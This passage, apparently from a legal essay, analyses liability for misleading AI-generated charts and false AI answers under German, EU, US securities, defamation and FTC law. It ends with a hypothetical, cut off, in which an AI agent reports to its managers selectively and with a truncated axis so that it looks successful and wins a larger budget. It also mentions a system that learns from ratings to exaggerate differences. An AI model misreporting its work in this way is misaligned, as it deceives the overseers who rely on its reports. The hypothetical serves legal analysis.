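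Two of the publishers' complaints failed. One was about the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected payments unethically, which neither overview contained. PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, reports that the court thought a reader might at most infer it. A court can't prohibit an inference unless the text makes it inevitable. A firm that complained about an overview containing a chart with a cut axis would face the same problem if the overview printed the right figures, because the reader infers "three times as large" from the bars. The rules on unfair competition are broader, since they cover overall impressions.

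The injunction is provisional. Google told reporters in June 2026 that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*), and ordinary proceedings could follow.

Two earlier German rulings support the same conclusion as Munich's. On 10 September 2025 the Frankfurt regional court accepted in principle that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a business under competition law, but dismissed the case because the overview, about surgery, wasn't false. Two weeks later the Hamburg regional court applied the law of personality rights to a made-up claim by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

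One Berlin ruling conflicts with Vetrugno's view that the German rulings are converging. On 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a perfume company's complaint about a search engine whose AI answers listed cheap imitations of its scents. The judges held that a reasonably attentive user recognises such answers as a new format for search results and doesn't expect the operator to create content of its own. In their view, the content depended on what others had published, and the operator didn't steer it.

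The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different legal tests. The perfume company's trade mark claim could succeed only if the operator was using the brand names in its own commercial communication. The company's unfair competition claim failed because a perfume seller and a search engine aren't competitors. The facts also differed, since other websites had compared the imitations with the originals, while no website had linked the Munich publishers to the scam companies. But the courts also gave opposite answers on whether users see an AI summary as the operator's own statement, and a higher court will probably have to choose between them.

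Under the Munich approach, an overview that invents a 46% margin is Google's statement because no source contains that figure. If the overview instead repeats a company's misleading claim that its margin "soared" and links to the company's page, Google has a better argument that the statement is not its own, and the Berlin judges would probably accept it.

### Section 230 and American defamation suits

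In the United States, the main obstacle to suing a provider over what its system writes may be Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from someone else. The statute protects social media companies from liability for most of what their users post. It does not protect a company for information that it helped to create, so the question for AI is whether the model's output comes from the provider or from other people.

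The law professors Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content, because when a model invents an accusation, there is no other author to blame. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Providers can answer that a model recombines other people's writing at a user's request, much as a search engine does when it extracts a snippet. This argument is most plausible when a chatbot accurately summarises a named page. Whether Section 230 covers AI output remains an open question.

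Courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. If a chatbot displays a company's own chart unchanged, the misleading axis is the company's work, and Section 230 should protect the provider. If the chatbot plots correct figures from the company's accounts on an axis that starts at 38%, the chatbot added the misleading part.

The first major American ruling on AI defamation was decided on grounds other than whose statement the output was. Fred Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of defrauding and embezzling money from a gun rights foundation. Walters, who had no part in that lawsuit, sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company for three independent reasons, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

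First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because he had seen ChatGPT's warnings about its limits, had a copy of the real complaint, and soon found that the accusation was false. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it acted with *actual malice* (knowing or reckless falsehood), the standard that also came up in the Iowa Poll cases. Third, Walters had suffered no harm.

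Warnings therefore helped OpenAI in Georgia, but Google wasn't helped in Munich by the fact that its answers could be checked. One difference is that the Georgia judge considered the only person who had seen the answer, and that reader was unusually well informed. The ruling is still useful to providers, because most AI answers have only one reader. The judge didn't hold that the words weren't OpenAI's.

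A case against Google may decide more. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleges that its chatbots falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault. Google replied that Starbuck had misused its tools to produce the statements and hadn't named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the case go ahead. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage and put off the new questions about AI.

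A business that can prove lost sales would face fewer obstacles than Walters did. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. A private company may also have to prove only carelessness. A false figure about a firm's debts or product failures could do similar damage.

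### Who "makes" a statement to investors

A company's liability under Rule 10b-5 often depends on whether it made the misleading statement. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the maker is the person with "ultimate authority" over a statement, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. An investment adviser had helped draft a fund's prospectuses, but the fund, a separate legal entity, had issued them, so the adviser hadn't made the statements. The Court compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who drafts a speech but leaves the speaker in control.

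The speechwriter comparison fits a company's use of AI fairly well. If a finance team asks an AI system for a chart and puts it in an earnings release, the company makes the statement because it decides whether to publish, and the AI provider is in the speechwriter's position. A caption such as "Chart generated by ChatGPT" wouldn't shift responsibility, because the company would still have chosen to show the chart to investors.

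Someone who isn't the maker of a false statement can still be liable for spreading it. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), an investment banker emailed investors a message, with content supplied by his boss, that said a company had $10 million in confirmed assets. He knew the company had disclosed total assets of less than $400,000. The Supreme Court held that someone who knowingly spreads another person's false statement, intending to defraud, can violate the parts of Rule 10b-5 that forbid fraudulent schemes. An employee who emails investors an AI system's figure, knowing it is wrong, would be in much the same position.

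| Situation | Probable maker under *Janus* | Who else could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| A company puts an AI-drawn margin chart in an earnings release | The company | An employee who knowingly circulated a false chart |
| A broker's chatbot sends a customer a chart that no employee has seen | The broker, which decides what the tool may send | The provider, if it knowingly or recklessly helped a fraud and the SEC sued |
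| A general-purpose chatbot gives an investor a false margin | Arguably the provider | A user who forwards the figure to investors, knowing that it is false |

The second row is the least certain for a deployer. No human exercises authority over the particular chart, so the broker could argue that nobody "made" it. A firm could then escape liability by removing its staff from the process. A court could avoid this odd result by treating the decision to connect the chatbot to customers as the exercise of authority, much as the Hamm judges did with Aesthetify.

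In the third row, the provider controls the system and nobody else decides what it will answer. But a provider that has no interest in the share and doesn't know the figure is false would almost never have the required state of mind.

### Whose knowledge counts?

The law doesn't recognise intent or recklessness in an AI system, so a claimant who must prove scienter has to find it in a person, possibly the programmer.

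The leading case on that approach is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange with a program that set its own prices. After a technical failure on the exchange, the program sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 knew the buyers were mistaken about the price, so the court had to decide what a program's owner "knows".

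The majority looked at the programmer's state of mind, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set an extreme price as a fallback for times when market data ran out, and hadn't planned to exploit other traders' mistakes, so Quoine lost. The judges relied on the program being deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. Jonathan Mance, a British judge who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

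The majority's test works badly for a language model. The model's developers don't choose a price or a percentage for any particular situation, and they can't know that a particular customer will receive a chart with the wrong margin. A claimant who had to prove that the developers knew about that chart would nearly always lose. The developers may know that the model often invents figures of a certain kind, but knowing about a risk is closer to recklessness.

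Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately built bias against him into its model, and part of his evidence is the chatbot's own output to that effect. Judge Adams declined to rule out, before the parties had exchanged evidence, that the system could review its own programming, so the allegation survived. But a chatbot's statements about its makers' motives may be as unreliable as its statements about Starbuck. Internal emails and test results would be far better evidence.

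When a user publishes an AI system's figure, a claimant can examine what the user knew. US courts generally describe recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger the person knew about or that was too obvious to miss. Suppose a finance officer asks an AI system for this year's margin and publishes its answer of 46%, although the company's accounts, which the officer could have checked in a minute, show 44%. If the officer also knew that such systems invent figures, a court might well find recklessness. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined lawyers who had filed court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and found bad faith partly because they had consciously avoided checking.

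Test results strengthen this argument. In tests by Tang and colleagues, 49% of the infographics from the best image generator passed every check. If errors are independent, a firm that publishes ten infographics from that generator unchecked has a 1 − 0.49^10 ≈ 99.9% chance of publishing at least one with an error. Anyone at the firm who had read the results would know that at least one was almost certainly wrong, though not which one. The argument is weaker if the faults are minor, such as a missing icon.

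A distorted design differs from an invented number because the user can see it. An officer who publishes the two bars can claim ignorance of their effect on readers, but not of how they look.

A large company may also avoid liability when one employee knows that the tool invents figures and another, who doesn't, publishes them. Some US courts refuse to combine what different employees knew, so there the claimant must show that a single person had the required state of mind. Using AI to draft figures could make that person harder to find.

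Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, proposed a way around these problems in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that the law should apply objective standards to the conduct of AI systems instead of looking for intentions in them. A court could presume that a system intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether it met a standard of reasonable care. The people and companies that build and use the system would then be responsible. Ayres and Balkin's central argument is that a business shouldn't owe the public less care when it replaces an employee with software.

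Under a presumption of intent, a court would treat the AI system as having meant to exaggerate the difference between the two bars. The exaggeration is foreseeable because, as the Yang studies found, most viewers overestimate differences when the axis is cut. A human designer who kept a spreadsheet's default axis could still argue that it was an honest mistake, so an AI-drawn chart would be judged more harshly than an identical human one. A standard of reasonable care avoids that problem because a court can apply the same test to both charts.

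American judges couldn't simply adopt either standard for Rule 10b-5. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court derived the scienter requirement from the wording of the statute behind the rule, so Congress would have to change that requirement. In suits by public figures, the actual malice requirement comes from the First Amendment, which Congress can't change by ordinary legislation.

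Many rules on misleading charts require no intent to mislead, so they avoid the problem of finding intent behind a figure that an AI produced. These include the FTC Act, the FDA's advertising rules, FINRA's content standards, section 11 as it applies to issuers and the EU's ban on misleading practices. Where negligence is enough, as under section 17(a)(2), a claimant can ask whether the company tested the tool and checked its output.

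In Germany, a court can order a company to stop making a false claim without finding anyone at fault. Fault matters only if the company then breaches the order, and the Hamm court threatened Aesthetify with fines only for culpable breaches. If the chatbot gave the doctors a false title again, the company would have to show what it had done to prevent the error.

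## Can an inaccurate answer from a chatbot be consumer deception?

Even if a court treats a chatbot's figure as the provider's own statement, whoever brings the case must still show that the statement broke a rule. Under the FTC Act, the misleading point has to matter to a consumer's decision about a product. That is easy to show when a broadband company's own assistant exaggerates how happy its customers are. It is less clear when a general-purpose chatbot compares two broadband companies, because the only product its provider sells is the chatbot.

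In July 2026 the FTC proposed a way around this problem. It argued that providers advertise their systems as trying to be accurate, so a provider that secretly steers answers towards another goal deceives the people who use or pay for the system. On this theory, the deception is in how the provider sells the chatbot, and the steered answers show that the provider broke its promise.

### The order behind the proposal

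President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, as part of a campaign to replace differing state AI laws with one national policy. According to the FTC, the order told the agency to address the legal implications of state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". The commissioners released a draft on 1 July 2026 by a vote of 2–0 and took comments until 31 July.

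The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency does not appear to have adopted, changed or dropped it since. The law firm Spencer Fane had thought a final version might come by the autumn (*FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, 2026).

Adopting the policy statement would change less than its title suggests. In a policy statement, an agency tells companies how it means to use its existing powers, and the FTC would still have to prove each case. The FTC's 1983 statement on deception summarized decades of decided cases. In March, the think tank TechFreedom (2026) pointed out that none of the agency's consumer protection cases involving AI seemed to have produced a decision on the merits, so there was no case law on AI to summarize.

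### How the FTC gets from a slogan to deception

The FTC first quotes AI companies' marketing, including the slogan "Like an expert in your pocket", xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and Anthropic's description of its chatbot Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". It concludes from these that AI companies have told the public, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".

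It then argues that people rely on this promise when they ask about their health, money and relationships, and that more than 90% of the time they don't check the answers. If a company has trained its system to pursue a goal that users didn't ask for and wouldn't expect, users are paying for a product that doesn't work as advertised and may act on answers that are worse by design. The FTC considers that likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point, which is its usual test for deception.

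The 90% figure comes from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. Spencer Fane describes it as the share of answers that people accept unchecked, but PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes it as the share of users who don't check. These shares can differ. If every user checked one answer in eleven, about 91% of answers would go unchecked, even though every user checked some.

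The FTC's main example of steering is a company that trains a model to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts. Other examples include building in "equity" goals and avoiding politically sensitive subjects without telling users. The FTC would treat steering the same way whatever the company's motive, including profit, public pressure or compliance with a state law.

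Some undisclosed aims are acceptable. The FTC recognises that systems must balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance, and that a user may want fiction. It also exempts refusals to produce illegal content and limits that prevent cyberattacks.

### Mistakes, design choices and disclosure

Under the proposal, a wrong answer that results from the technology's limits, often called a *hallucination*, doesn't by itself violate the FTC Act. A provider can still face FTC action if it understates how often these errors happen, as the FTC alleged Workado did with its 98% accuracy claim.

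This distinction keeps providers from being liable for every invented statistic, since no provider can currently avoid inventing some. But it isn't entirely clear, because "resource constraints" are partly the provider's own choice. Suppose a provider's tests show that its chatbot cuts the axis on a third of its bar charts, and that adding one line to the chatbot's instructions would fix most of them, but the provider does nothing. The proposal's examples of steering don't fit, because the provider has no hidden goal. Yet the charts aren't the best the provider could produce within its limits, which is what the FTC believes it promised.

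A provider that steers its system can avoid deception by telling users. The FTC would expect it to make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of the ones users requested or would otherwise expect. A clause in the terms of service or a one-time notice later moved into fine print wouldn't be enough. The further the system departs from what people expect, the more prominent the disclosure has to be. Chatbot users may never return to the page where the provider explained its aims, so a provider with a serious conflict of interest would probably have to disclose it beside the answers it affects.

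### The two bars from a chatbot

Suppose someone choosing a broadband company asks a general-purpose chatbot to compare customer satisfaction. The chatbot finds the right figures, 40% and 44%, but draws the two bars on an axis that starts at 38%. The result under the proposal depends on why the axis starts there.

| How the chart came about | Likely result under the proposal |
|---|---|
| The chatbot cut the axis by mistake | Not deception in itself |
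| The chatbot cut the axis by mistake, and the provider advertises reliable charts despite tests that show frequent faults | Possibly deceptive, because the advertising overstates performance |
| The company with 44% pays the provider, which built the chatbot to favour it and told nobody | Probably deceptive |
| The provider favours paying companies but explains this beside every comparison | Less likely to be deceptive, if users notice the explanation |
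| The user asked for a chart that makes the gap look big | Not deception of the user, who got what they asked for |

A chart with an undisclosed sponsor in an apparently neutral chatbot answer fits existing FTC precedents well. The FTC has long required people to disclose that a company paid for their endorsement, and in 2015 it issued a policy statement on advertisements that consumers may not recognise as advertising.

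A sponsor's influence could also be subtle. Cutting a chart's axis by accident exaggerates the lead of whichever company is ahead. A system built to favour a sponsor could cut the axis when the sponsor leads and start it at zero when the sponsor trails, and many of those charts would look defensible individually.

Providers also train systems on people's ratings of their answers. If people prefer charts that show a striking difference, a system may learn to truncate axes without anyone deciding that it should. Its charts then serve a goal that users didn't ask for, but the FTC's examples involve companies that chose to distort. A court would probably treat the learned behavior more like a technical fault, at least until the provider found out about it.

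### Did the companies promise that?

The most detailed criticism comes from Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, accepts much of the FTC's reasoning, including that AI products have no exemption from the Act, that motive is irrelevant, and that companies shouldn't be liable for ordinary hallucinations. His main objection is that the FTC has assumed the promise on which the rest of its argument depends.

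Under the 1983 statement, the FTC must first find that a company made a claim. Under *Kraft*, it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, to show an implied claim that isn't obvious. Sayyed argues that the FTC has instead taken slogans from several companies and derived one promise for the whole industry. He regards many of the slogans as *puffery*, meaning obvious exaggeration that consumers don't take seriously. He wants evidence of what people understood from each company's slogans.

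He adds that the 90% figure shows that people rely on the answers, not what they expect from them. Someone who never checks an answer may still expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with safety, legality and tone. The FTC accepts that systems pursue several aims, so it has to explain which undisclosed aims would surprise people. In a footnote, it concedes that the exact line "may be difficult to draw".

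This objection is strong against "Like an expert in your pocket" and weaker against "safe, accurate, and secure", because a company can test accuracy. The FTC could answer it by commissioning a survey. Respondents might well expect a chatbot not to favour a sponsor but have no settled view on how it should handle contested history.

The FTC has less evidence that companies steer their systems. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026) notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one was a conventional case about overstated abilities. Fentonmiller's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) complains that the agency doesn't identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Sayyed traces the main factual support for the steering theory to one Fox News article about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He thinks an agency that requires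 advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims should hold itself to a similar standard.

Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples concern equity, disparate impact and "left-wing ideology", but in a footnote it exempts refusals on safety grounds without considering what consumers expect. Yet a user whose request runs into an undisclosed safety limit also doesn't get what they wanted. He recommends one neutral rule for all undisclosed objectives. It would apply only where the FTC can prove that consumers had a specific expectation and the departure from it is material. That rule would suit charts better than the FTC's version, because a company is more likely to distort a chart for money than for ideology.

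The proposal's aim has some support. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies agrees that the integrity of AI systems is becoming a consumer protection issue as people depend on them for financial, legal and medical help, but considers the proposal incomplete. The State Attorneys General (2026) also agreed with the FTC on several points, including a shared mission to protect the public from deception.

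### Who decides what is true?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants the FTC to drop the proposal and writes that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth" (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026). The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations have also asked the FTC to withdraw it.

The legal argument relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media moderation. The Supreme Court reaffirmed that a company's choices about how to select, order and present content are a form of expression, and that the government can't step in to correct a balance of content it dislikes. If training a chatbot involves similar choices, punishing a company for training it towards "equity" looks like punishing a point of view. But the Court didn't decide whether training an AI system counts as expression,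 and Justice Amy Coney Barrett treated AI as an open question in a separate opinion. The ACLU (2026) argues that people use AI models in general for some purposes the First Amendment protects and others it doesn't.

Courts generally give much less protection to misleading commercial speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court repeated that fraud is one of the few traditional categories of speech that governments can regulate based on content. The FTC can therefore reply that it is policing how companies sell chatbots, and that they remain free to train them as they like as long as they are open about it.

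That reply works well for the sponsored chart, because the FTC could prove its case with the sponsorship contract and the chatbot's instructions, without deciding which broadband company is better. On a disputed question of history it works badly, because the agency would have to establish the accurate answer before showing that the provider had steered away from it. Judges have also protected false statements about politics, as in the cases over the Iowa Poll, and the International Center for Law & Economics complains that the FTC largely avoids asking when a chatbot's answers are protected speech.

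The disclosures raise a separate constitutional problem. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require advertisers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information. "This company pays us to promote its products" would qualify, but a notice that the chatbot "puts ideology above accuracy" would not, because many providers would dispute that description. Sayyed suggests that the FTC ask only for a factual account of what the system aims to do.

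### Overriding state law

The FTC's most far-reaching claim concerns Colorado's AI law. In April 2026, a federal court paused enforcement of the original version in a suit brought by xAI, and the state rewrote the law in May. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The FTC argues that the new version of Colorado's law could still push companies to distort accurate answers to avoid liability for outcomes that differ between groups of people. A company that did so secretly would be deceiving consumers under federal law, even if it did so to comply with the state law. The FTC also argues that federal law overrides a state law that requires such deception.

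Sayyed thinks this argument defeats itself. Deception depends on a mismatch between what a company tells people and what it does. If disclosure removes the mismatch, a company can comply with both state and federal law by following Colorado's law and telling its users. He adds that courts decide whether federal law overrides state law, and that they give little weight to an agency's opinion on this question in a non-binding document. Spencer Fane warns that a future administration could use the same theory against state laws that the current one supports.

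The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for low-income consumers, disputes the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, it accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to address discrimination as ideological distortion.

Statistics can settle part of this disagreement. Suppose a lending system predicts that 12% of borrowers in one district will default. If only 8% do, lowering the forecast makes the system both fairer to the district and more accurate. If 12% do default, lowering the forecast to 8% to match the district next door makes it wrong. The FTC's argument applies only to the second case, and a regulator would need the default records to know which case it had.

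### Is a chart easier to judge than an opinion?

The law firm ZwillGen argues that the FTC's approach "cannot be coherently applied to real world technology". A language model answers questions about tax, grief and poetry, and no single score could cover them all. Sayyed accepts accuracy as a meaningful benchmark for factual questions but not for marriage advice, where many answers are defensible. He would limit the FTC to things it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named.

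Much of a chart passes that test. Anyone with the survey can check whether the chatbot printed 44%, left out a company, or drew the bars in proportion. Tang and colleagues tested image generators with thousands of yes-or-no questions about such points. Even when experts disagree about the size of a distortion, as with the methods that score the two bars at 20 and 2.7, they agree on its direction.

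A cut axis is harder to judge on a line graph than on a bar chart, as the temperature and bitcoin graphs showed. The FTC could therefore fairly safely call a cut axis on a bar chart inaccurate, but it would need evidence about the audience before objecting to one on a line graph.

A chatbot's selection of data is even harder to judge. If a user asks whether a company's customers are becoming happier, the answer may depend on whether the chart covers two years or ten. The survey data do not determine the correct starting year, so a regulator would have to ask what the user wanted to know. Judging an opinion involves much the same difficulty, although here the regulator can at least see which data the chatbot left out.

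This could catch a well-meaning provider. Suppose the provider tells its chatbot to describe a side effect's rise from one patient in 10,000 to two as "one more person in 10,000", because "double the risk" frightens people away from useful drugs. Both descriptions are accurate. The instruction resembles the steering that the FTC condemns, because it serves a goal that users didn't request and the provider hasn't disclosed. But it also gives patients the figure that they most need and that drug companies often leave out. Under the FTC's test, the outcome would depend on whether patients expected to see the doubling as well. The provider could avoid the question by having the chatbot give both figures.

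## Which misleading AI charts does no rule reach?

The FTC's proposal targets providers that hide an aim or break a promise, but a chatbot can draw a misleading chart even if its provider does neither. Suppose a private user asks a general-purpose chatbot a question, and it replies with two bars, at 40% and 44%, on an axis that starts at 38%. Both numbers are correct, but the user thinks the gap is large and acts on that belief. Nobody paid for the answer, and nobody at the provider knows the chart exists.

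The recent rulings that treat AI output as the provider's own statement give this user little help, because the user still needs a rule that covers the chart's subject. The rule that applies depends on what the bars show.

### An investor asks about a company

Suppose the bars show a company's profit margin in two successive years. The rules on prospectuses, fund advertising and brokers' messages bind issuers and regulated firms, and the provider is neither. Rule 10b-5 binds everyone, including people who never traded the shares, but it requires scienter, which the provider will almost never have. Section 17(a)(2) requires only carelessness, but it covers people who obtain money or property through a misstatement in the offer or sale of a security, and the provider sells subscriptions, not shares.

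Adviser law looks more promising, because an investment adviser owes its clients a fiduciary duty and the SEC can act against it for negligence. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser to include anyone who, for compensation and as part of a regular business, issues "analyses or reports concerning securities", which might cover a paid chatbot that charts companies' results. But the Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

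The leading case on this exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe's advisory firm lost its registration after he was convicted of several offences, including misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, one of which had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, and advertised a weekly stock chart service. The SEC sued to stop him.

All eight justices who took part ruled for Lowe, and five relied on the exclusion. They concluded that Congress meant to regulate "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns", whereas Lowe sent every subscriber the same newsletter. They read "bona fide" as describing the publication rather than the publisher, so his criminal record didn't matter. The other three justices thought Lowe was an adviser, but that the First Amendment didn't allow the government to stop him publishing altogether.

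A chatbot fits only part of this description. If an investor asks how a company's margin has changed, the answer is impersonal, since anyone who asked would get much the same chart. But it has no general or regular circulation, because the chatbot produces it for one person on request. The five justices noted that the SEC had shown no "individualized, investment-related interactions" between Lowe and his subscribers. The trial court had barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone or individual letter, and Lowe didn't challenge its ruling against a hotline for personal advice. A chatbot that asks about a user's savings and retirement date before recommending a share is more like the hotline than the newsletter.

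Some personalisation may be compatible with the exclusion. According to *Judge Dismisses Case Against Seeking Alpha*, an article by the law firm Katten, subscribers to the investment website Seeking Alpha can link their portfolios and get email alerts about the shares they hold. But the website mainly personalises which alerts subscribers get, while a chatbot composes the whole answer for the user.

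So adviser law probably doesn't apply when an investor asks only for the margin chart, but it may apply when an investor asks what to do with a particular portfolio. The truncated axis misleads both investors equally. The five justices had "no doubt" that factual information about past transactions and market trends was protected speech, although nobody had alleged that Lowe's publications were misleading. They noted that the mail-fraud statute and Rule 10b-5 still applied to publishers, but both require an intent to deceive or something close to it.

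British financial regulation has a similar boundary. *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 FCA report on AI in retail finance by a team under Sheldon Mills, explains that regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance more often gives information or narrows the options. A chart of past margins is information. The review warns that general-purpose AI may shape people's financial decisions "without clearly undertaking regulated activities".

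### A patient asks about a drug

In the United States, the FDA's advertising rules don't cover a chatbot's misleading bar chart of how many patients responded to an old drug and a new one unless a company that makes or sells the drug, or someone acting for it, is responsible for the chart. The rules would apply if the manufacturer had paid for the chart. It is less clear whether they apply if the manufacturer writes its web pages so that chatbots will pick up its figures, because the company is responsible for those pages but didn't draw the bars or choose the axis.

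EU law can reach further. In *Damgaard* (2009), the Court of Justice held that information about a medicine can count as advertising even if the person spreading it is completely independent of the manufacturer and the seller. The information must still be designed to promote the medicine, so the rule probably doesn't cover an unsponsored chatbot answering a neutral question.

A patient who was harmed, for example by giving up an old drug that worked, could also sue for the injury, but American courts have been reluctant to hold publishers liable for wrong information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher because product liability law didn't cover the ideas in a book and the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

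A chatbot provider has a weaker claim to that protection because it has no independent author to rely on. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that distinction, a charting tool that always starts its axis just below the smallest value looks like a design defect, while a wrongly recalled response rate looks more like content. The patient might therefore have a better claim over a chart that plots correct figures on a misleading axis than over one with an invented figure.

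### A shopper asks about a product

Consumer law applies to a misleading chart only if the chart is linked to something the speaker sells or promotes. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, for example, covers a trader's conduct only if it is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. Suppose a chatbot draws a misleading bar chart comparing two broadband companies' satisfaction scores. The chatbot's provider is a trader, but it supplies the chatbot and not the broadband.

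The Court of Justice considered a similar gap in *RLvS* (2013). A free German newspaper had marked two articles as sponsored instead of as advertisements, which German law required. The court held that the directive didn't apply to the newspaper's publisher, because the articles promoted other companies' products and were unlikely to affect anyone's decision to pick up the paper. An AI provider can make the same argument more easily if nobody paid it for the chart.

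The rule may still reach a provider's statements about its own service. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, and the court held that misinforming even a single customer could be a misleading practice. So if a chatbot tells the shopper that its charts are always drawn to scale, that claim may break the rule even though the chart itself doesn't.

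A shopper could argue that the chatbot itself is defective. A 2019 EU directive requires digital services, including many provided in exchange for personal data, to have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect. The main remedies are a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract. But if the chart persuaded the shopper to pay €5 a month more for broadband, a discount on the chatbot wouldn't return the extra €60 a year.

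### A voter asks about a poll

Hardly any rule applies when a chatbot's misleading bar chart shows two parties' support. The British offence covers only false statements about a candidate's character or conduct. American constitutional law protects most false political speech, so an accurate figure on a misleading axis is even more likely to be protected. The disclosure rules in France and Canada mainly concern a poll's first publication, and the chatbot is repeating a poll that someone else has published. The EU's regulation on political advertising doesn't apply to an unpaid, neutral answer.

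The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to reaching these charts. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to elections and public debate. A provider with that status might have to act if its chatbot regularly misrepresented poll results. But the duty concerns the service as a whole, so a voter couldn't use it to get one chart corrected.

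| Who asks | Closest rules | Element that fails | What could bring the chart within a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Rule 10b-5; Investment Advisers Act | Scienter; the provider may not be an adviser | Advice fitted to the user's own holdings |
| Patient | US drug advertising rules | Responsible speaker | Payment by the manufacturer |
| Shopper | FTC Act; EU unfair practices directive | Setting: the provider isn't promoting the broadband | Commission from the broadband company, or a false claim about the chatbot |
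| Voter | UK offence on false statements about candidates | The figures are true and don't concern a candidate's character | An invented figure about a candidate's conduct |

### A user who wants the distortion

A user might type "make the gap look as big as you can" and post the resulting chart on social media. The chatbot would probably comply, since the AI models in the ChartAttack experiment drew misleading charts from correct data when instructed to. The chatbot wouldn't have misled the user, and the user would be the speaker because the audience gets the chart from them.

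The prompt would be strong evidence of intent, but intent matters only if some rule applies to the post. If the user owns the shares and wants to sell them at a higher price, Rule 10b-5 covers the margin chart. If the broadband company pays for the post, the FTC's endorsement rules cover the satisfaction chart.

European law is stricter about shares. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain has kept in its own version, prohibits spreading information that is likely to give misleading signals about a share's price, if the person knew or ought to have known it was misleading. The person doesn't have to own or sell the share. One private answer to one investor would hardly move a price, but a popular post could. A regulator might try to apply the rule to a provider whose chatbot gave thousands of investors the same distorted chart, because "ought to have known" is much easier to prove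 than scienter.

An unpaid enthusiast who posts the broadband chart breaks none of these rules, and neither does a party supporter who posts the poll. The FTC has sometimes pursued companies for giving others the means to deceive. It used that theory against the AI writing tool Rytr, but later set the order aside. A similar case against the provider of a general charting tool now looks unlikely.

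### An agent that misleads its own managers

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the job of raising customer satisfaction and reporting on it every quarter. The score falls from 47% to 40%, then rises to 44%. The agent's report leaves out the 47% and shows the other two scores as bars on an axis that doesn't start at zero. The managers conclude that the agent is doing well and give it a larger budget.

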